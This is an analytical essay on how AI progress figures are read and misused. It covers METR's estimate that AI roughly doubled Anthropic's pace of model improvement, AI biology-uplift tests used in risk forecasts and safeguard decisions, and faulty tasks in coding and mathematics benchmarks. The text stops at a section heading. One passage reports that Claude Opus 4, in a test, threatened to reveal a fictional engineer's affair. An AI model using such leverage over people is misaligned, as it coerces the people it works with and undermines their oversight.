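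The curve turns small differences in score near the top of a test into larger differences in capability. If a is 1, a model gains one unit of capability by going from 50% to 73%, and also by going from 88% to 95%. A few wrongly marked questions can therefore change the index of a model near the top as much as a large change in score would further down.

A model's index value does not show which tasks it is good at or who tested it. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and takes other results from leaderboards and other outside sources, whose methods it knows in less detail. Its database gives a source for each score, but someone who copies only the index value loses those sources. The formula would estimate a different capability for Claude 3.5 Sonnet depending on which of its two GPQA scores, 55% or 65%, was used, and the index value alone would not show which.

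Anthropic's own version, which METR calls AECI, includes scores for unreleased Anthropic models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd writes that he could not get a clear explanation of how the two indices differ. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, while progress in mathematics affects the upper end of Epoch AI's more. If so, Anthropic's index is probably the better guide to whether AI can speed up AI research, but a rise in it is weaker evidence of improvement in other skills.

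### Dividing one slope by another

METR estimates that AECI scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, scores rise as much in a year as they previously did in almost 23 months.

An advantage of using a ratio is that the arbitrary unit cancels out. If Anthropic multiplied every value on its index by ten, the ratio would still be 1.9. But the ratio depends on a point at the top of the scale meaning as much as a point at the bottom, and there is no independent measure to check this against.

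The ratio is also sensitive to errors around the date where the two periods meet. Suppose a hypothetical index rose by 10 points a year for the 19 months up to October 2025 and by 19 points in the year after, a ratio of 1.9. If the scores around October 2025 were all two points too low, correcting them would raise the earlier growth rate and lower the later one, and the ratio would fall to 1.5. METR's estimate uses many models, so one badly scored model would not have this effect, but an error shared by the models of that period could.

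A ratio of 1.9 can mean that recent progress is unusually fast or that earlier progress was unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR gets only 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Across all the methods METR tried, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 excludes the lower part of that range, so it does not cover all the uncertainty from the choice of method.

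Anthropic had already published lower estimates of the speed-up: 1.5 or more in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and 1.7 in the documentation for Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says its figure is higher because it added data from models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says that with only the public models, one could still claim that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks the unreleased models settle that argument.

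Outsiders cannot reproduce the results that raised the estimate most. The figures 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 are successive estimates from much the same data, so a forecaster should not count them as independent confirmation.

### What METR concluded

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for internal models, data on the computing power and efficiency of training, and records of how much Anthropic's staff use AI. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

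The headline estimate of "around twice" is a judgement based on all this evidence, whereas the 1.9 comes from the index alone. Most of the METR staff on the project agreed with the headline estimate, though the team had disagreements. The estimate compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and covers only "well-specified tasks". METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3. Anyone who puts the estimate into a risk model should use this range rather than the narrower interval, because METR chose it after weighing doubts that the index cannot capture.

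METR also lists reasons it could be wrong in either direction. The speed-up may be smaller than it looks because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, or because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It may be larger because some growth rates have recently risen further, and because the index has sometimes lagged behind the models' real-world effects.

A change in slope does not show what caused it. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, including its own index, and linked this to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. That explanation does not require AI to be doing the research. In Anthropic's case, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and calls this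 number very uncertain too.

Anthropic's employees gave far higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, about double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR says the interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, but if a reported 12-fold gain is consistent with a doubling, the surveys can't narrow the estimate much.

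Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a test for such claims. If AI makes a company four times as productive, the company should be equally happy to keep AI or to give it up in exchange for every technical employee doing four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings. The essay calls it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached this point.

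METR had objected to this kind of evidence before. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of its staff, which covered 16 people according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

A different "2x" figure refers to the output of Anthropic's researchers, whereas METR's November figure measures the improvement of models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. From that eightfold increase, Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone had more than doubled the researchers' effective output. He assumes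 that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and notes that others at METR disagree with him. Doubling researchers' output would not necessarily double the pace of model improvement, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments.

### Is 2x over the threshold?

The LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information* quotes the threshold in Anthropic's policy as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". Benzinga (2026) describes the company's August assessment as comparing the current speed of research with what it would be if Anthropic had no AI to help. METR compares the present with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. These are three different baselines, and METR's ratio also includes acceleration not caused by AI.

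Before comparing the 1.9 with a threshold for acceleration caused by AI, a reader has to subtract the part of the increase that AI didn't cause. The total increase is 0.9 times the old speed. If AI accounts for 80% of that, it has added 0.72, so the acceleration attributable to AI is a factor of 1.72.

But speed-ups may multiply rather than add, in which case the 80% should apply to the logarithm. AI then contributes a factor of 1.9^0.8, or about 1.67, and other causes contribute a factor of 1.14. A third method follows Benzinga's wording, so that without AI, Anthropic would keep only the other 20% of the increase and work at 1.18 times its old speed. Dividing 1.9 by 1.18 gives a factor of 1.61 for AI.

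The table applies the three methods to METR's headline figure and to both ends of the interval, always with a share of 80%.

| Overall speed-up | 80% of the added speed | 80% of the logarithm | Speed with AI divided by speed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.40 | 1.38 | 1.36 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 1.61 |
| 2.0 | 1.80 | 1.74 | 1.67 |
| 2.8 | 2.44 | 2.28 | 2.06 |

Using METR's central figures, the part of the speed-up due to AI is below 2 under all three methods. It would reach 2 if the overall speed-up were 2.25, 2.38 or 2.67, depending on the method, and all three values are inside METR's interval.

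Two further problems affect the estimate, the first lowering it and the second raising it. The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration in October 2026, while the 1.9 is an average for the year, and METR believes that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. If AI's average share over the year was 60%, the first method gives 1.54 instead of 1.72. Anthropic's staff were also already using AI during METR's reference period, so "pre-AI-assisted" progress must have been slower than the progress METR used as its baseline. If AI had already made Anthropic 16% faster in that period, the 1.72 becomes 2.0. Whether Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed can therefore depend on a modest assumption about 2024 and 2025.

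In its August 2026 public risk report, Anthropic concluded that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". It said it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that models did too well on them to show further gains.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR used the private numbers to calculate the speed-up behind one leading indicator and got 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

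METR is right about this. "Less than two" is accurate for both 1.97 and 1.2, but a reader would respond very differently to those two numbers. Anthropic reported only that its estimate was below the threshold, leaving out how far below it was and how uncertain it was, which mattered most in a case this close.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's "early warning threshold". METR's Cotra goes further in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, writing that, from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic appears to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Her reading is reasonable if the policy counts all acceleration. If it counts only the part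 due to AI, METR's central figures support "plausible" better than "crossed". Even so, a company that waits until its best estimate is clearly over an early warning threshold loses much of the advance notice the threshold was meant to provide.

### How others used the figure

News reports mostly kept the number and put the qualifications further down. Chan and Huamani begin *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* by writing that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. This turns a 19-month average into a single date and leaves out "well-specified tasks". Later they restore the condition about tasks, explain that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, and mention the disagreements within METR, so a reader who finishes the article is well informed.

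The summary at the top of KSL's version, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, says that Anthropic is "accelerating AI development twice as fast as last year". Read literally, this means that the acceleration has doubled, rather than the speed. A car that goes from 50 to 100 kilometres an hour has doubled its speed, but it may be accelerating no faster than before.

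METR's finding on bottlenecks went through a similar change. The group saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding had changed several times during the study and it was not confident in the result. The Indian Express reported this under the label "No bottlenecks". Mowshowitz writes near the top of his newsletter that there are no clear bottlenecks, and gives METR's doubts further down.

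Mowshowitz reports the range of 1.3 to 3, but he also puts the result several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario and says that a naive extrapolation could mean less than a year until AI systems fully take over their own development. METR's ratio alone can't support a date, because a forecaster would also need to estimate how far AI still is from that point and whether the speed-up will continue.

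An even looser use appears in the preface to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary. The editor Patrick Wood, who wrote the preface, keeps his own estimate of how long AI capabilities take to double, which he set at 3.1 months in August and cut to 3.0 after reading METR's report. He finds METR's argument sound and notes that the report mentions acceleration 153 times. METR's intervals are on the same page, but he does not explain how any of its numbers lead to 3.0.

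More careful forecasters could make a less obvious mistake. Suppose a forecaster already assumes that METR's time horizon doubles every four months, a rate taken from recent models, then reads that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed and cuts the four months to two. The forecast now counts the same acceleration twice. METR's figure is a reason to shorten a forecast based on the older trend, but a forecast based on 2026 data already includes much of the acceleration.

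### Relying on evidence that Anthropic withheld

Under the terms of the study, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR could disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the removed material. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public version includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

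Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. This is a serious argument, because a measurement of how quickly a dangerous technology is advancing is less useful if publishing it speeds the technology up.

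The August risk report is another reason to give outsiders this kind of access. The public knows how close Anthropic's private estimate was to 2 only because METR read the private version and was free to say that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models.

METR writes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Outsiders cannot redo the analysis or test a rival explanation on the same data. Anthropic also chose what to remove while preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome evidence of rapid progress. Readers cannot rule out that the cuts were misleading, though none of this shows that they were.

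METR says that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to fit it together. So although Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than it was allowed to make public, the unpublished evidence is a poor reason to treat the estimate as more precise than METR does. A risk modeller can still use the estimate as they would a well-informed expert's judgement, giving the whole range from 1.3 to 3 and noting that some of the evidence is not public.

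McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of how fast it is progressing and where it stands against its policy. Mowshowitz would rather have Congress subpoena METR's full report. If Congress kept the contents confidential, people outside the AI companies could check METR's reasoning without giving competitors the details McCandlish wants to protect.

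## Biology tests in estimates of epidemic risk and in release decisions

Anthropic had already been unsure whether a model crossed a threshold when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons, so it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. Two months later, TIME ran the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict".

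The decision and the headline both drew on tests of AI in biology. An exam, a planning exercise and a trial in a physical laboratory measure very different things, but people often quote their results together as if they all measured the same danger. So far, the closer a test has come to real laboratory work, the less AI has helped.

### An exam, a planning exercise and a laboratory trial

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio, is a written exam on troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the new AI model Beam, counts 279 questions, 172 of which need images, and covers only the text questions. It notes that the VCT measures knowledge rather than the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

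*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reports that expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The marking is strict. In the version of the test Anthropic uses, an answer earns credit only if it selects every correct option and no incorrect one. On a question with five options, someone who judges each option correctly 74% of the time would get the whole question right about 22% of the time. At 85% per option, the score would be 44%, so a model can score twice as high as the experts without knowing twice as much.

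The planning exercise comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The laboratory trial comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), where LLM stands for large language model. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI on harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus.

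| | Virology Capabilities Test | Planning trial for Claude Opus 4 | Laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | An AI model alone | Groups of 8–10 people | 77 novices with AI, 76 without |
| What they produced | Exam answers | Written plans | Physical samples |
| Time allowed | Not applicable | Up to two days | Eight weeks |
| Comparison | Expert virologists | People with only the internet | People with only the internet |
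| Result | Leading models beat the average expert | Average score of 63% against 25% | 5.2% against 6.6% finished the three core tasks |
| Main omission | A human user | Materials and hands-on skill | Buying materials and setting up a laboratory |

### A forecast that depended on an exam score

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the survey behind TIME's headline. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records (superforecasters), how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change in thirteen scenarios where AI had reached a new capability by early 2026.

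In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year without any condition and at 1.5% in this scenario. Most participants did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030. The experts answered between December 2024 and February 2025. In a result from April 2025, the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team.

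TIME combined the two findings and wrote that recent developments could mean that human-caused pandemics are five times more likely than a year earlier. As evidence that AI had met the condition, it cited a result in which AI outperformed PhD-level virologists, but it did not mention the team comparison that the forecasters had considered. TIME was right that AI had met the condition, because the institute had made that comparison, but it was wrong to conclude that the risk had therefore risen fivefold.

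### Why "five times more likely" does not follow

Neither number describes the risk a year earlier. Both are forecasts for 2028, and the 0.3% already allows for the chance that AI would do well on the VCT. For one consistent forecaster, the two numbers are related as follows:

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × q

Here p is the probability that AI matches the top team by early 2026, and q is the risk in 2028 if it does not. If p is 10%, q is 0.17%, and the risk is nine times as high if AI matches the team as if it does not. If p were above 20%, q would have to be negative, though the medians of a group need not fit the equation exactly. The factor of five therefore compares the risk in one possible future with the probability-weighted average across all of them, rather than the present with the past.

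A forecast conditional on a test score doesn't necessarily mean that the score causes the risk. A forecaster who expected AI to reach this level after 2030, but is asked to imagine it happening in early 2026, will probably also imagine that AI has advanced faster in every other way. Suppose a forecaster thinks an early pass would have two equally likely explanations. Either AI can really guide a novice through the work, which would put the risk at 2.7%, or the exam was easier than it looked, which would put it at 0.3%. The forecast is the average, 1.5%. If later evidence cuts the chance of the first explanation to 10%, the forecast falls to 0.54%, even though AI has met the condition. The two forecasts are consistent because the first didn't take the later evidence into account.

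The experts' other answers suggest that they read the exam score as a sign of wider abilities. The institute also asked them to assume that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. This assumption is far more alarming than a good exam result, yet the median risk under it was 1.25%, slightly below the 1.5% for the exam. The difference may be noise, but experts who thought the VCT measured only troubleshooting knowledge should have estimated a clearly lower risk for the exam result than for the influenza assumption.

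The medians also don't show how much forecasters disagree. The institute's summary charts a 95% interval for each median, which shows how precisely the survey estimated the median, not how much the answers varied. The institute later asked 77 people a similar question and published the spread of their answers. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%. The second value is 200 times the first, so a fivefold change is small compared with the disagreement about the starting point.

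The later survey also comes closest to testing the fivefold claim. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe it in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. It took place after August 2025, when o3's result was already public. If forecasters had revised their views as the earlier answers implied, the median should have been near 1.5%, but it stayed where it had been. The comparison is imperfect because the new panel had a different make-up and the new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, though this broader definition should have raised the answers.

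TIME did warn that forecasts of very rare events are unreliable and that the participants had misjudged the pace of AI. It also reported that the institute planned to survey the same experts again to find out whether their estimates had risen as they had said they would. The headline already presented the higher estimates as the experts' prediction.

### What the laboratory trial found

The trial by Hong and colleagues ran from June to August 2025, over 39 four-hour sessions. Participants had almost no laboratory experience. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. The staff judging the samples did not know which group had produced them.

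The main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so on these numbers alone, AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates nearly equal.

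The researchers had planned for much higher rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A standard calculation suggests that a new trial would need around 320 people in each group, about four times as many as in this one, to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%.

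The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model after the fact. It estimates that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. Other results also point to a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps, and 68.8% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group.

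One person can therefore cite the trial as showing that "AI did not help" and another as showing that "AI made novices 40% more successful". Both statements leave out the interval, and they refer to different outcomes. The 5.2% and 6.6% are for finishing three tasks, while the 1.42 is for a typical single task. Both intervals happen to end at 2.62, which makes the two results easier to confuse.

A risk modeller could make a worse mistake by applying the 1.42 to every step of an attack. If an attack has three steps and AI makes each 1.42 times as likely to succeed, simple multiplication gives an overall ratio of 1.42³, or about 2.9. But the researchers' own model estimates the ratio for the three core tasks at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so 2.9 is above the whole interval. The multiplication wrongly treats an average over possible tasks as the effect on each of these three.

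Hong and colleagues suggest that models that beat experts on exams might help novices so little because experts write the exam questions, in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image to the models, though most VCT questions include one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

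The trial may overstate what a real attacker could do, because it simplified some tasks and supplied the materials and laboratory, which an attacker would have to obtain. It may also understate it, because real attackers could take longer than eight weeks and people may get better at using AI. The models are also from mid-2025, and newer ones make fewer of the errors that held participants back. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate of risk, so a modeller who enters 1.42 as the uplift from "AI" in late 2026 is ignoring their warning.

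### How forecasters used the trial

Parry and colleagues had asked their 77 forecasters to predict the result. The median prediction was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. The virologists did worst, predicting 30% and 40%. The superforecasters came closest, predicting 8% and 16%, and the biosecurity experts were in between. The comparison is noisy because the subgroups are small, but it is a reason not to assume that virologists are the best judges of how much AI will help novices.

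After seeing the trial result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of epidemic risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together, but participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result, so some of the agreement may come from copying.

The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the other group succeeded. Their median risk in that case was 0.7%, compared with 0.3% before. In their judgement, a fivefold increase in novices' laboratory success would slightly more than double the risk of a major outbreak. This makes sense because the outbreaks in question include laboratory accidents and attacks by people who need no help from AI. The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast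 for the AI group's success rate was 7% if somebody repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if they did so in 2030.

A report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, bases a risk model on the kind of result a laboratory trial can produce. It assumes that AI increases the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and that AI produces significant results in a study of attack planning. The annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. If those deaths come from the 0.5-percentage-point increase, the model assumes about two million deaths per epidemic.

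In percentage points, the AI group's success rate in the trial was 1.4 points lower, with a rough 95% interval from 10 points lower to 7 points higher. This interval excludes an increase of 10 points, so the trial is evidence against an increase as large as the one in the report, at least for novices using mid-2025 models for eight weeks. It could not exclude a doubling of a low success rate. A reader who has only the ratio of 0.79, or only the words "no significant difference", can't make this comparison.

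### Claude Opus 4 and the 2.8 limit

Anthropic's planning trial measured something further from an attack, but the company used the result directly in a decision. Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and all its earlier models were at level 2. Level 3 addresses the threat of a model that could significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic concentrates on biological weapons because they could do the most damage.

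The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of criteria. The control group, which had only basic internet resources, scored 25% ± 13% on average. The group that could also use Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63% ± 13%. Anthropic divided the second average by the first and reported an uplift of 2.53. It had decided that an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk and that 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable.

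The measured uplift was on the acceptable side of the line, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the need for level 3, and the error ranges support this judgment. The system card does not define the ± 13%, so the table gives an approximate 95% interval for the uplift under three possible meanings, assuming nine people in each group.

| Meaning of ± 13% | Interval for the uplift of 2.53 |
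|---|---|
| Standard deviation of individual scores | 1.8 to 3.6 |
| 95% interval for the group average | 1.4 to 4.4 |
| Standard error of the group average | 0.8 to 7.6 |

All three intervals include 2.8. Much of the uncertainty comes from the control group, because a small change in a low score has a large effect on the ratio. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been 2.8. With the same averages, Anthropic would have needed nearly 120 people in each group to get an interval entirely below 2.8, even under the first and most favourable meaning.

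The upper threshold may have been impossible to reach. Ho and Berg point out that five times a control score of 25% would be 125%, and Anthropic does not explain whether the scale goes that high. Anthropic's alternative threshold was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If this means the difference between the two scores, the AI group would have needed 105%. If the scale stops at 100%, no model could have reached either threshold, however dangerous it was. Anthropic also does not explain in the system card where the 5 and the 2.8 come from. Keeping the grading criteria secret may deny attackers useful information, but as Ho and Berg argue, publishing the range of possible scores would hardly help anybody build a weapon.

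The uplift of 2.53 is a ratio of average marks for written plans, so it doesn't mean that Claude Opus 4 makes an attack 2.53 times as likely to succeed. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so if success means a plan without any, both groups had a success rate of zero. An analyst who multiplied a 5% chance of success by 2.53 to get 12.7% would be using a number the trial never measured. Anthropic calls text-based trials substantially weaker proxies for real-world scenarios, and writes that it is unsure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world.

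The company's other evidence was mixed. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists noted substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process. The model beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor and well short of Anthropic's threshold of 27. On the first of two long virology tasks, its best score in five attempts was 0.83, above the 0.80 at which Anthropic would consider level 3 confirmed. For another biology test in the same document, however, Anthropic preferred the average score of 0.45 to the best of 30 attempts, 0.81, because an attacker could not check which answers were correct. Using the best attempt is sensible for showing that a model is safe, because it makes the test harder to pass, but it is weaker evidence that a model is dangerous.

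The VCT did not influence which models got the stronger, level 3 safeguards. Anthropic regarded the test as saturated because its earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already beaten the average expert. Yet Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that Sonnet 3.7 did not require level 3. Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, also beat the experts and stayed at level 2.

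### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

Anthropic's policy is to apply the stronger safeguards unless the company has determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold, so a model gets them when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* states that the company had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 actually required them.

A simple cost comparison explains why somebody might choose such a rule. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, H the harm that the safeguards would prevent if it is, and C their cost. The safeguards are worth having when

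p × H > C

In an invented example, safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent $2 billion of harm if the model is dangerous, so they are worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds 1%. A finding that the model is dangerous would need a probability close to 100%. An outsider who hears that the company has applied the safeguards can conclude that the probability was above 1%, but not whether it was 2% or 90%. Anthropic had also prepared the level 3 safeguards before any model needed them, which probably made them cheaper to switch on.

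Because the rule responds to uncertainty, a company with small, noisy trials will fail to rule out danger more often than one with large, precise trials, even if their models are identical. This gives a company a reason to pay for better tests if it finds the safeguards costly. If the rule instead required proof of danger before safeguards applied, poor tests would delay the safeguards, and a company could avoid them by testing less thoroughly. Ho and Berg note that AI companies already have an incentive to test or report too little.

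Ho and Berg conclude that the existing tests are not strong evidence that AI can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that Anthropic was largely justified in applying its precautions. A model that does badly on these tests probably adds little risk, while one that does well may or may not be dangerous. In the later laboratory trial, participants had access to Claude Opus 4 and got little measurable benefit. This doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong, because nobody had that result in May 2025 and its interval still allows for a substantial effect.

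### When others cite the precaution as proof

It is misleading to cite the precaution as evidence of the danger. TIME did a mild version of this in its article on the fivefold risk, which said the forecasts echoed concerns raised by OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had warned that AI tools were reaching the ability to meaningfully assist people trying to make biological weapons. SecureBio made the VCT, helped test o3 for the forecasting study, and helped develop the long virology tasks in Anthropic's assessment, so the forecasts and the companies' warnings are less independent than a reader would naturally assume. As with the papers that Greenberg traced, the repeated claims rest on less evidence than the number of sources suggests.

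The biology results prompted Anthropic to activate level 3, but Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail* attributes the decision to a different test. It describes how Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair, then reports that Anthropic activated level 3 "in response".

Even attentive readers can struggle to distinguish a model that has reached level 3 from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quoted the company's statement that the step was "precautionary and provisional" and said they were slightly confused about the difference. The safeguards are the same in both cases, so the difference matters only to people who use the decision as evidence, such as risk modellers.

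The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, kept more detail in its *Human uplift trials* (2025). The entry on Anthropic lists the group sizes, the time limit, what each group could use, who did the grading and the pages of the system card. The entries for six other developers, including Meta, contain only "None". Ho and Berg mention an uplift trial for Meta's Llama 3, so the Meta entry presumably covers only newer models, but a reader could easily take it to mean that Meta had never run one.

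## What happens downstream when a benchmark is found faulty

Even a score with a full record of its test conditions can mislead if the tasks are faulty. In 2026 OpenAI and Epoch AI reported large numbers of faulty tasks in three widely used benchmarks, two for programming and one for mathematics. By then, charts, forecasts and an official assessment of AI safety had already used the old scores, and few of these seem to have changed since.

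### What OpenAI and Epoch AI found

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. The model gets a project's code and a description of something to fix, and hidden tests check whether its solution works. OpenAI created the set in 2024 from an older benchmark, after engineers checked 1,699 of its problems to filter out faulty ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faulty problems remained.

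OpenAI re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had serious faults. In 49, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, and in 26 they checked for features missing from the description. For example, the tests for one problem import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

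The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, and problems with unfair tests are likely to be among those. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

Those 362 are more likely to have the opposite fault, tests that let bad solutions pass. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed AI solutions that had passed the tests and would have rejected many of them. Maintainers can reject working code for its style, though, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that the tests passed a bad solution.

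OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of one problem and its solution when given only the problem's ID. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks.

In July 2026 OpenAI retracted that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. It covers the whole public set but assumes that every unflagged task is sound. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the full set, which estimated that 15 to 24% of tasks are unsolvable.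 Its author told the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of original mathematics problems, many of which take specialists hours or days. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists a second version, released on 12 June, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. Scores rose and the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's posts.

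### How faulty tasks change a score

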